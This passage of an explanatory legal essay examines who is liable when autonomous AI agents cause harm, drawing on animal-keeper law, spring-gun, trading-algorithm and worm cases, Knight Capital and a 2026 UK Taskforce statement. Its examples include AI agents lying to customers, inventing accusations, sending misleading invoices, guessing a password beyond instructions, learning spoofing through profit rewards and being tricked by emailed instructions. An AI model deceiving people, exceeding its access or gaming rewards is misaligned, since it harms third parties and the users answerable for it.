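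The law does not have to choose only one of them, because an animal can have several keepers. The Court of Appeal mentions an earlier decision, *Flack v Hudson*, in which a horse bolted at an approaching tractor. The owner knew that agricultural machinery frightened the horse, but the rider did not. Both were keepers, and the court held that the owner could be liable to the rider. A developer that rents out a model without mentioning a dangerous tendency it knows about is in much the same position as the owner. If the developer instead publishes the model for anyone to download, it gives up much of its power to contain the risk, and whoever runs a copy looks more like the keeper.

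Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio think the comparison with animals is misleading because people create robots entirely. On their view, engineers fully understand a robot's circuits and programmers have written its instructions, so the law should treat robots as manufactured products with some unpredictability. The legal scholar John Danaher replies in *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) that people have also shaped domestic animals by breeding them for generations, and that some software is opaque even to the people who build it.

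Danaher's reply about opacity has grown stronger, since nobody wrote the rules that determine what a language model puts in an email. But Johnson and Verdicchio are right that an AI agent, unlike a tiger, has a maker. A rule that held only keepers responsible, and counted only the user as a keeper, would leave out the maker, who has the most influence over how the agent behaves.

### What a keeper has to know

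Suppose the printmaker's agent runs on a model that has never caused her trouble, but other people's agents running on the same model have lied to customers. In *Welsh v Stokes and Another* (2007), the English Court of Appeal held that a keeper can know how a particular horse will behave in certain circumstances because she knows how horses in general behave in them. By analogy, a user who knew that this model often lied when sales were poor would know this about her own agent too, even if she didn't know that sales were poor that week.

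The Act requires the keeper to actually know about the tendency, so a user who had never read about the lies might escape liability. The *Restatement* is stricter here because it requires only "reason to know". A developer could rarely plead ignorance under either rule if its own tests had revealed the problem.

The two systems differ again when every model has the same fault. The *Restatement* test is whether a tendency is abnormal for the animal's category, so if all AI agents sometimes make false statements, doing so is not abnormal. After *Mirvahedy*, a tendency that the whole species shows in particular circumstances can still make an English keeper liable. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how one defines the category. One English judge held that courts should compare a dog with others of its breed if the breed is established. A comment in the *Restatement*, which the Washington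 Court of Appeals quotes in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), suggests that future courts might treat one sex of a species separately if it is unusually dangerous. A model family could be treated as a breed, though a developer can change a model's tendencies overnight with an update, and users may not notice.

Krook sees a more basic problem, which is that a user may have no way of knowing that an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only rarely and at random. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly finds the reasoning about dog owners adequate for predictable harms, since an owner should know that a dog can bite. A user who knows only that agents sometimes do something strange knows much less than Mrs Henley, who could have described what a frightened horse would do. If "AI agents are unpredictable" counted as knowledge of a dangerous characteristic, almost every user would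 meet the third condition, and the law would in effect treat every agent as it treats a tiger.

### Tiger or dog

Some scholars would accept that result. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar Anat Lior compares AI to a tiger and argues that whoever uses it should be liable for the harm it causes, even if the user was not at fault. She admits this view is not popular at the moment. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that David Vladeck took a similar position in 2014, suggesting that strict liability might be the only stable way to allocate responsibility for advanced systems.

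The comparison with domestic animals supports a milder rule. In 2009, Schaerer and colleagues, whom Danaher quotes, proposed holding owners of semi-autonomous machines liable for "negligent supervision", as owners of domestic animals are. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that an AI agent may be like a Pomeranian, a pitbull, a fox or a wolf, depending on how domesticated and how dangerous it is.

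Weinstock's approach is more plausible than putting all agents in one category, but the law would have to classify each agent by how someone has configured it. The law can classify a tiger by species because a tiger has its teeth and claws wherever it lives. The same AI model, however, is close to a Pomeranian if it can only suggest captions for the printmaker's posters, and closer to a wolf if it can move a bank's money or run code on other people's computers. A user who added a dangerous tool could therefore turn a tame agent into a wild one.

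*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying strict liability to all AI harms, as the law does to lion tamers. One reason for caution is that users do not receive all the benefits their agents produce. Suppose an agent is expected to earn its user $100, save other people $80, and cause $120 of harm to strangers even if the user takes reasonable care. Running it would leave society $60 better off, but a user who had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $20 and would not run it. Ramakrishnan also considers such "externalized benefits" in comparing negligence with strict liability for the large models on which agents run. With one figure changed, the example can equally support strict liability. If the agent saved other people nothing, running it would leave society $20 worse off, but a user who was liable only for carelessness would still run it.

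Some evidence suggests that strict liability is costly for keepers. Horse & Hound's *MP calls for strict liability to be lifted* reports that after *Mirvahedy*, the British government consulted on amending the Act to ease the burden of insurance premiums on keepers. But higher premiums do not show that the rule is bad, because without it people like Mirvahedy would bear the cost of their own injuries.

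Arbel, Salib and Goldstein object that when nobody could have prevented the harm, making the human behind an agent pay "supplies no deterrence". Strict liability won't make that person run the agent more carefully in such cases, but it can still affect whether she runs one at all, for how long and with which tools. It also compensates the victim, which may be reason enough to impose it.

Pearson (2026) would instead give end users a "negligence shield", partly because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. The argument is more persuasive for someone who asks a chatbot a question than for someone who leaves an agent alone with a budget for a month. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the law professor Ryan Calo doubts courts would generally impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. If both are right, a stranger harmed by a carefully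 built and carefully used agent might have nobody to claim against. *Acting with AI* favours strict liability mainly where an AI system is a simple tool with a defect, but accepts that such liability would compensate victims better where no evidence remains of how the person and the system worked together.

The printmaker's rival would gain little from the existing keeper rules even if a court applied them to the printmaker's agent. Sections 20 to 23 of the *Restatement* were written mainly for physical harm, and a false accusation harms a reputation. The $2,000 the printmaker wasted on advertising is her own loss, and keepers have always had to bear their own losses. The rules would fit much better if her agent drove a delivery robot into a cyclist.

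## Knowledge and intention fixed before the process runs

Under the keeper rules, the keeper's intentions hardly matter. But in fraud, most serious crimes and some contract disputes, a court has to decide what a person knew or intended at a particular moment, which is difficult if only a machine was acting then and its owner was asleep.

The simplest machine of this kind is a spring gun, a firearm rigged to shoot whoever disturbs it. Edward and Bertha Briney lived several miles from an empty Iowa farmhouse they owned, which people had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to an iron bed there and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Mr Briney first aimed it at the height of an intruder's stomach, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door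 and lost much of his lower leg.

Mr Briney testified that he had been "mad and tired of being tormented" but had not intended to injure anyone. A jury awarded Katko $30,000, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The court quoted an older US Supreme Court opinion, according to which the injury from such a trap is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it".

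Briney could not have intended to shoot Katko in particular, since he had no idea Katko would come. But his intention could be conditional. When he loaded and aimed the gun in June, he settled that anyone who opened the door would be shot in the legs. Nothing was left to decide when Katko opened the door in July, so it makes sense to date the intention to June.

Justice Larson dissented, objecting that his colleagues had assumed an intention to shoot. Both Brineys had said they only wanted to frighten intruders, and he thought a jury should have had to decide whether that was true. The evidence against them was strong, because frightening a burglar doesn't require a loaded shell. Still, Larson was right that the design of a device is evidence of an intention and not the intention itself. Iowa's legislature later made the question less important. *Spring guns and traps* in the Iowa Code (2017)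 makes it a crime to set a gun or trap for a person to spring if it can cause serious injury, and the section doesn't mention any wish to hurt.

### Ether at 250 times the market rate

A trading program is harder to judge than a spring gun because it can do exactly what its programmer wrote and still produce a result he never expected. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

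Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. A program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place these orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because the setting that should have raised an alarm was off. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the orders that remained.

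B2C2, a trading firm, sold on the exchange through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped if there weren't enough orders, so Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On the night of 19 April, the shortage of orders caused the exchange's software to classify two customers as no longer able to cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin, when the market rate would have been about 12.4 bitcoin. One of the customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the software spent some 3,000 on its behalf.

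Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Under its own terms a filled order was irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side is wrong about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that its customers had believed they were paying close to the market price, and that Boonen had designed his fallback to profit from such errors.

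### What the programmer knew

Four of the five judges rejected this defence. They thought the customers had not been wrong about any term of the contracts, since the programs on both sides had set the price as their designers intended. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The majority also considered whether B2C2 would have known about the mistake if it had been relevant.

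Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened. The majority did not want to count only knowledge at that moment, because then no one who traded by program could ever be caught exploiting a mistake. It therefore looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contract. The main question was whether he knew, or ought to have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. He did not have to foresee the particular mistake. If he learned of the problem after writing the program but let the program run in order to profit, that knowledge would count too.

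Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had reduced it twice, first from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He knew that the exchange might run out of orders, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would accept his price and did not consider in any detail how someone might. The majority said he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" to know about the customers' mistake in advance.

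The words "only ever" make the test lenient. Boonen realised that someone's error could lead to a trade at his price, but an error was only one possible cause. Another programmer could escape in the same way by thinking of one honest reason, however far-fetched, why somebody might pay 250 times the market rate. The majority limits this by also considering what the programmer ought to have known, so a judge can decide that no reasonable programmer would have believed such a reason.

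The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. It added that B2C2's software did just what Boonen had programmed it to do and could not develop its own responses. A program can have the first property without the second. A language model with its random element switched off will, in principle, give the same answer to the same prompt every time, as an image generator does with a fixed seed, even though nobody wrote a rule that produces that answer.

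The argument depends on the second property. The judges could trace the price of 10 bitcoin to a line of code, and the code to a man who could explain why he wrote it. Tracing a language model's output in the same way ends at billions of numbers that a training process set. The trial judge anticipated this difficulty and expected the law to develop as disputes arose, particularly where a computer could be said "to have a mind of its own".

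### The email at 6.15 the next morning

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, thought his colleagues were requiring an unreasonable degree of foresight. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 on the morning after the trades with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", so he had recognised the error as soon as he saw the trades. The majority replied that his state of mind after the trades came too late to matter. It also thought the email sounded like a sign of surprise rather than of a plan to profit from such an error.

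Lord Mance proposed asking what any reasonable trader would have thought, had he known what was going on that night. If the trader would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, then in Lord Mance's view a court should be able to undo the trade, at least where this harms neither the other side nor an innocent third party. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He also imagined a mouse eating through the cable between the exchange and its pricing program, and thought it would still be unjust for B2C2 to keep the money, even though nobody would be at fault.

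The majority called this kind of test artificial. The parties had chosen to trade without seeing each contract first, and a court that imagined them meeting on a trading floor would give them a right of review they had not bargained for. Lord Mance answered that the law of mistake helps people even though they could avoid most of the situations it covers by writing better contracts.

His test is especially useful for AI agents because it works the same way however the program came to behave as it did, so no one has to trace the price to a line of code. But what someone would have known can support only certain conclusions. Telling Boonen to give back a windfall does not accuse him of anything. Convicting him of fraud because of what he would have known had he been awake would be quite different. Lord Mance pointed out that criminal courts also judge dishonesty by an objective standard, but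 they start from what the defendant actually knew.

Lord Mance's test would probably not let the printmaker recover the money her agent spent on advertising at ten times the usual price. Nobody who can buy ether elsewhere knowingly pays 250 times the market rate, but people do sometimes overpay badly for advertising, and the seller might reasonably have thought that she was one of them. The majority's approach would not help her either, since the agent accepted the price as stated and was wrong only about what advertising is worth.

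### Orders that nobody was meant to accept

Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, fared much worse than Boonen because the design of Coscia's program showed what he wanted. He was convicted of spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

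If Coscia wanted to sell copper futures above the current price, his software first placed a small order to sell at the price he wanted. Then it placed much larger orders to buy, at prices that rose towards his. Other traders' programs reacted as if these orders were real demand, the price went up, and his small order was filled. The software cancelled the large orders and then did the same in reverse to buy the futures back at a lower price. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks in 2011 he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

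Coscia had commissioned the software from a programmer, Jeremiah Park, who testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or once one was partly filled, or once the small order was filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36 per cent of his small orders but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. When a commodities regulator asked Coscia why only the large orders had this protection against being filled, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

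Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The court replied that an honest trader wants each order to go through in some circumstances and cancels it if they do not arise, while Coscia never wanted his large orders to go through. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that the same court again treated spoofing as fraud in August 2025, in a case against three former JPMorgan traders.

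The statute requires an intention to cancel at the time of each order. Coscia can't have thought separately about each of 450,000 orders, since his software might place several within a second. The court inferred a standing intention from the program's design, much as one can infer Briney's intention from a loaded gun. That inference is reasonable when a program works as its owner ordered, but not after a malfunction like the one at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

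It would also fail for a program that discovered spoofing by itself. Suppose a bank trains a trading system by rewarding it for profit, and the system learns to place large orders and withdraw them. Its trading record might look just like Coscia's, but the record would show only what the system does, because nobody at the bank asked for a decoy or wrote a rule for cancelling. Once someone at the bank reads and understands the record, however, the bank is in the position the Singapore majority described, that of a person who learns what the program is doing and lets it run for profit.

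### A worm that copied itself too often

In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how poor computer network security was. He meant the worm to spread without getting in anyone's way, and did not intend the damage that followed.

The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would defend their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Copies piled up until computers around the country slowed or crashed. Morris tried to stop the worm, according to the Casebriefs summary of the case.

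The statute in *United States v. Morris* (1991) punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, disagreed. It noted that "intentionally" stands before the words about access, and that Congress had dropped a second mental requirement, which an earlier version had placed before the words about damage. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give Morris's sentence as three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. They also quote the later statute, which has separate offences for recklessly damaging a computer and for simply causing damage and loss, both after intentional access without authorisation.

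A rule like this makes cases about autonomous processes much easier to judge, because a court has to find intention only for the first step. The rule is also fairly easy to defend, because Morris had no right to enter those computers, and someone who does wrong on purpose has little reason to complain about being held responsible for the unexpected results.

But the rule applies only if the first step was wrong and the person intended it. If the printmaker sends her agent into her rival's email account to look for customers, and it accidentally deletes the account, she is in much the same position as Morris. If she asks it only to find customers and it guesses the rival's password on its own, the rule does not apply, because she did not intend the access.

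### Buying at random from an illegal market

The Random Darknet Shopper was an artwork whose makers could expect it to break the law without knowing when or how. In 2014 the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik (Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo) gave a program $100 in bitcoin a week. As Vice describes it, the program picked an item at random from Agora, an online black market, bought it, and had the seller post it to an art gallery for display. According to Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015), the purchases included ten ecstasy tablets and a scan of a false Hungarian passport.

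The artists chose the market where random selection led to the purchase of ecstasy. Even if only one in five listings there had been illegal to own, 12 random purchases would have had a 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 per cent, chance of including at least one such item. Under Article 12 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a person acts intentionally if he considers an offence possible and accepts that it may happen. By that definition, it is hard to call the purchase of the drugs unintended just because the selection was random.

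The public prosecutor in St. Gallen seized the work on 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, to prevent the drugs from endangering other people. In April the prosecutors decided not to charge anyone. Gorton (2015), in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*, reports that they considered possession of the ecstasy justified because it had sparked reasonable public debate. An act can be both intended and justified, as when a man pushes a stranger out of the path of a tram. So the decision did not settle whether the artists had intended to buy drugs, and no court ever considered the question.

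Near-certainty can't be enough by itself to make a result intentional. A company that runs a thousand buses can be almost sure that one of them will injure somebody this year, but nobody says that the company injures people intentionally. The artists' case differs because each purchase carried a large risk, while each bus journey carries a tiny one that the company tries to reduce. Adding a filter to exclude drugs would have made the work a different artwork.

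The printmaker is closer to the bus company. Suppose her agent publishes 300 posts in the month, and one in a thousand of its posts makes a damaging false claim about somebody. The chance of at least one such claim is about 26 per cent, and she would presumably prefer none. She would look more like the artists if she knew that one in ten posts was false and let the agent carry on because the false ones sold more prints.

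### Deceit without reading each message

In English law, liability for deceit also depends on a state of mind. Someone is liable if she makes a false statement, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true, and intends another person to act on it, and that person does so and suffers a loss as a result. Carelessness is not enough. When an AI system produces the false statement, the victim can't sue the system and has to find a human with the necessary state of mind, who may never have seen the statement.

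The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, addressed this problem in a statement on AI harms in July 2026. In its view, as summarised in the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, deceit requires enough human involvement in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment, but not necessarily human review of the particular output. The statement doesn't bind any court, and the firm notes that it is not yet clear how English courts will approach liability for AI harm.

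The clearest case would be a shop manager who configures a chatbot to tell every customer that only two items are left, regardless of the stock. She has never read the conversations, but she chose the lie, and the chatbot repeats it as mechanically as the Brineys' gun fired. A manager who tells the chatbot to say whatever closes the sale, true or not, has not chosen any particular lie, but she has shown that she doesn't care whether its statements are true, which is the kind of recklessness that deceit requires.

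Taken literally, though, involvement in "objectives or deployment" would include everyone who has ever set up an agent. The staff of Bottleneck Labs gave their Qwen agent the goal of making money and deployed it. The agent sent strangers invoices implying that they owed money. Nothing suggests that the staff knew about the invoices beforehand or did not care whether they were honest. Their instruction did not mention honesty. The involvement must therefore show that a person knew the system's statements were false or did not care whether they were true. Such evidence will often be missing, and according to New Law Journal, claimants will probably struggle to prove fraudulent intent where an AI system produces false information without human involvement.

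### When the goal is a single sentence

The printmaker asked an agent to sell her prints, but she wrote no fallback price and no rule for cancelling orders. The training of the agent's model shaped most of what it did next. The older tests can still apply to her only in some circumstances.

A goal alone can express a wrongful intention. If she had told the agent to convince people that her rival sells forgeries, she would have intended the accusation as plainly as Briney intended the shot, even though the agent chose the words. Coscia's instructions to Park, as Park remembered them, were hardly longer than a prompt. If Coscia had given them to an AI coding tool instead, they would have been nearly as good evidence against him, although the prosecution would not have had Park to explain how he understood them.

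Other goals imply a wrong without naming it. If she tells the agent, "Get me my rival's customer list by Friday," she doesn't mention stealing, but she can hardly expect it to get the list honestly. The Singapore majority's test depends on whether only a mistaken person would ever accept an offer. The corresponding test for a goal is whether the person knew that the agent could reach it only by doing wrong. This test works just as well when the agent has learned its behaviour, because it depends on the goal and what she knew about it. Few people will meet it, however, since almost any ordinary goal, including selling prints, can be pursued honestly.

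When the printmaker's goal is innocent, what matters is what she knew about the agent. Boonen designed B2C2's software, helped to run the company and knew the market, but in the printmaker's case the relevant knowledge may be divided between her and the model's developer. The developer may know that the model sometimes invents accusations but have never heard of her or her rival, while she knows the rival but doesn't know that the model does this. In *Armstrong v Strain*, an English case from the early 1950s about the sale of a bungalow, the courts refused to find dishonesty by combining the states of mind of two innocent people. The same reasoning would prevent a court from combining the printmaker's knowledge with the developer's.

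What she learns during the month may matter more than what she knew at the start. Suppose the rival writes to her on day 12 to complain about the accusation, and she reads the message but lets the agent continue as before. She then knows what it is doing, and under the Singapore majority's approach that knowledge would count for whatever it does afterwards. If she guesses what the message says and decides not to open it, the Singapore court treats this as actual knowledge. It calls such knowledge "Nelsonian", after the admiral who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye. But a person has to suspect something before she can be wilfully blind to it. If she goes away for 30 days, reads nothing and suspects nothing, she does not know about the accusation, and the complaint against her has to be that she should have checked.

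## Fault in setting up, watching and stopping a process

The printmaker who goes away for 30 days and suspects nothing may have been careless, even though she has not deceived anyone. Negligence does not depend on what she knew or wanted. A court can compare her conduct at each point where she had a choice with what a reasonable person in her place would have done. She chose the agent's instructions and accounts, how often to check on it, and, if something went wrong, whether to switch it off. Under this principle she is responsible for carelessness in those choices, whatever the agent then did.

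The principle applies equally to software that makes no choices of its own, and the best-documented case is of that kind.

### The eighth server

Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of a program for about 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. These facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that closed the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. The Commission regulates American securities markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

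The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

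In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would open on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and none did.

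Between 8.01 on the morning of 1 August and the market's opening at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so never stopped sending orders. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades, at roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed the market $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

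Senior staff saw the shares piling up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began running Power Peg too.

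The SEC thought that either a simple second check of the installation or a system for dealing with the emails could have prevented all this. Nobody at Knight intended any of the 4 million trades, but the firm was careless in 2005, in late July, at 8.01 and again after 9.30.

### Duties that apply before anything goes wrong

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with its own loss. It had broken some short-selling rules during the 45 minutes, but the main charge concerned Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under that rule.

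The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must write the controls down and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to prevent errors, so an error alone does not break it. This standard resembles negligence, except that a broker can violate it without harming anyone.

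A careless person who causes no harm owes nobody damages, but the SEC dated Knight's violation from July 2011 at the latest, more than a year before the router failed. It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems might also send out wrong orders. The SEC called the violation wilful, which in American securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule.

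Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, imposes a similar duty (*Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*). It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have systems that can cope with the volume, keep to suitable limits and do not send erroneous orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016) also requires a firm to have people with the skill to follow up automatic alerts, and holds it fully responsible for its trading software even if it bought the software from someone else (*General Organisational Requirements*). The FCA Handbook's *Testing environments* requires firms to test their algorithms on systems separate from the ones they trade with.

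Firms must also watch their algorithms in real time. The version of the rule at Better Regulation gives this job to both the trader in charge and a risk control function. The chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* adds checks on orders before they go out and "kill functionality", which lets a firm cancel its open orders at once. Britain kept such duties after leaving the EU. The PRA Rulebook's *Algorithmic Trading*, which applies to banks and large investment firms, repeats the main requirements of Article 17 almost word for word.

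A kill switch is useful only if someone knows when to press it. Knight's staff could see that something was badly wrong, but they had no instructions to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

None of these duties bind the printmaker, because she is not an investment firm, but they give a fair idea of what care involves when a process runs faster than its owner can follow. She could have tested the agent on made-up customers, capped its daily spending, and had complaints sent to her phone.

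### A statement on AI harm in English law

Where no special rule applies, a stranger whom an AI system harms by accident will usually have to sue in negligence, and English courts have decided very few such cases. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026 covers both negligence and deceit. A team of barristers, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, drafted it in consultation with a wider group of experts. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce.

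In Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, one of the firm's lawyers expects the Taskforce's statement to be highly influential even though it does not bind any court. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. He belonged to the expert group, so he is not a neutral judge of the statement's importance, but a statement from a body with this chairman is bound to have some influence.

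The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", by which the Taskforce means that the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control over the result. SCL explains that the Taskforce thinks these features matter legally, rather than the technical design. The definition should therefore still apply when engineers change how they build these systems. But autonomy comes in degrees, and the definition sets no threshold. Knight's router would be a borderline case, because its operators could neither explain nor control what it was doing, yet every order followed from code that someone at Knight had written.

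### Duty and standard of care

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the businesses that build, supply and use an AI system. The printmaker's rival has no contract with any of them. To succeed in negligence, he must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused him a foreseeable kind of loss.

Duty is often clear for the person who uses the AI. A radiologist owes her patient the same duty whether she reads a scan with software or with the naked eye. The duty is less clear for the company that built the software. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that the company may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that its tool probably made errors that radiologists would struggle to spot and that would cause harm. The company is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already issued updates to deal with risks.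 Withholding updates to avoid this duty carries its own risk, since A&O Shearman points out that failing to update could itself be careless and makes a claim more likely in the first place.

The Taskforce is more cautious about the liability of developers of general-purpose ("foundation") models. It thinks they will usually not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because these models have so many uses that it is hard to show a developer should have foreseen a particular one. But they may owe a duty where harm foreseeably results from a foreseeable use. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, connects this point with *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT told him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources.

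This caution seems right about how a model is used, but less so about the model's tendencies. The developer of the printmaker's model could not have foreseen a print shop with a local rival, but it could well have foreseen that the model sometimes invents facts about people, which is a danger in any shop. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights goes further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complaining that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

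The standard of care changes as practice changes. Courts will probably look at industry guidance and expert evidence, at how the defendant chose and tested the system, and at whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Mandagere reports that, for software that learned its behaviour from data, the Taskforce expects courts to concentrate on what data its makers gave it and how they tested its output. He adds that a claim might fail if a reasonable programmer would have found that type of failure hard to predict.

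Professionals can fall below the standard by using an AI system they do not understand, by leaving its output unreviewed, or by not using AI. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of an auditor whose client makes so many similar transactions that no person could review them all. An auditor who ignored software that could detect fraud among them might be negligent. So the law does not assume that a person is always the safer choice, and adding more human review may not solve every problem with agents.

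The rival would probably sue the printmaker for defamation before trying negligence. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce would treat anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication as a publisher. Someone is more likely to meet this test if she deliberately uses an AI system to make public statements for her business, as the printmaker does, or if she reviews its output beforehand. The printmaker gains little by leaving the posts unread, because Whittaker says several common defences will not cover wholly AI-generated statements that nobody reviewed.

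### Acts of a foreseeable kind

In its statement, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting by itself, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It adds that much will depend on what the system can and cannot do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have done.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) discusses this sentence under causation, where the issue is whether an AI system's own decision breaks the chain between a person's conduct and the harm. On that reading, the rival must still prove that the printmaker was careless, although the sentence alone sounds like strict liability with an exception for freak events. But the printmaker cannot use the agent's own decision as an excuse. The Taskforce compares an autonomous AI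 system to a child, whose acts usually do not break the chain even when they are deliberate.

The Taskforce treats misuse by other people differently. Suppose a stranger emails the printmaker's agent and tricks it into publishing the accusation. The Taskforce thinks neither a developer nor a deployer is likely to be liable for what a bad actor does with an AI system, just as a knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing. The exceptions are obviously dangerous systems and misuse that the developer or deployer could and should have prevented. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model can do far more damage than a knife. The comparison also seems to fit the printmaker badly, since an agent that reads strangers' emails and can publish anything is easy to trick, and she could have restricted what it published.

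Lawyers have drawn different conclusions from the statement about greater autonomy. Pinsent Masons concludes that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without people. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce admits courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. The two views are compatible if they concern different steps of the claim. A developer who releases a more autonomous system has more reason to expect it to act unsupervised, which supports a duty to build in safeguards. But a claimant will find it harder to identify the precaution the developer should have taken, particularly if several agents have been influencing one another for weeks.

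### Proving the cause when the records are missing

At Knight, it was easy to show that the missed server caused the trades, because anyone could read the code. With an AI agent, the claimant may have to show what the agent would have done under different instructions. The Taskforce thinks the but-for test will usually still work, and suggests that experts could run simulations to compare what the agent does with different inputs or safeguards.

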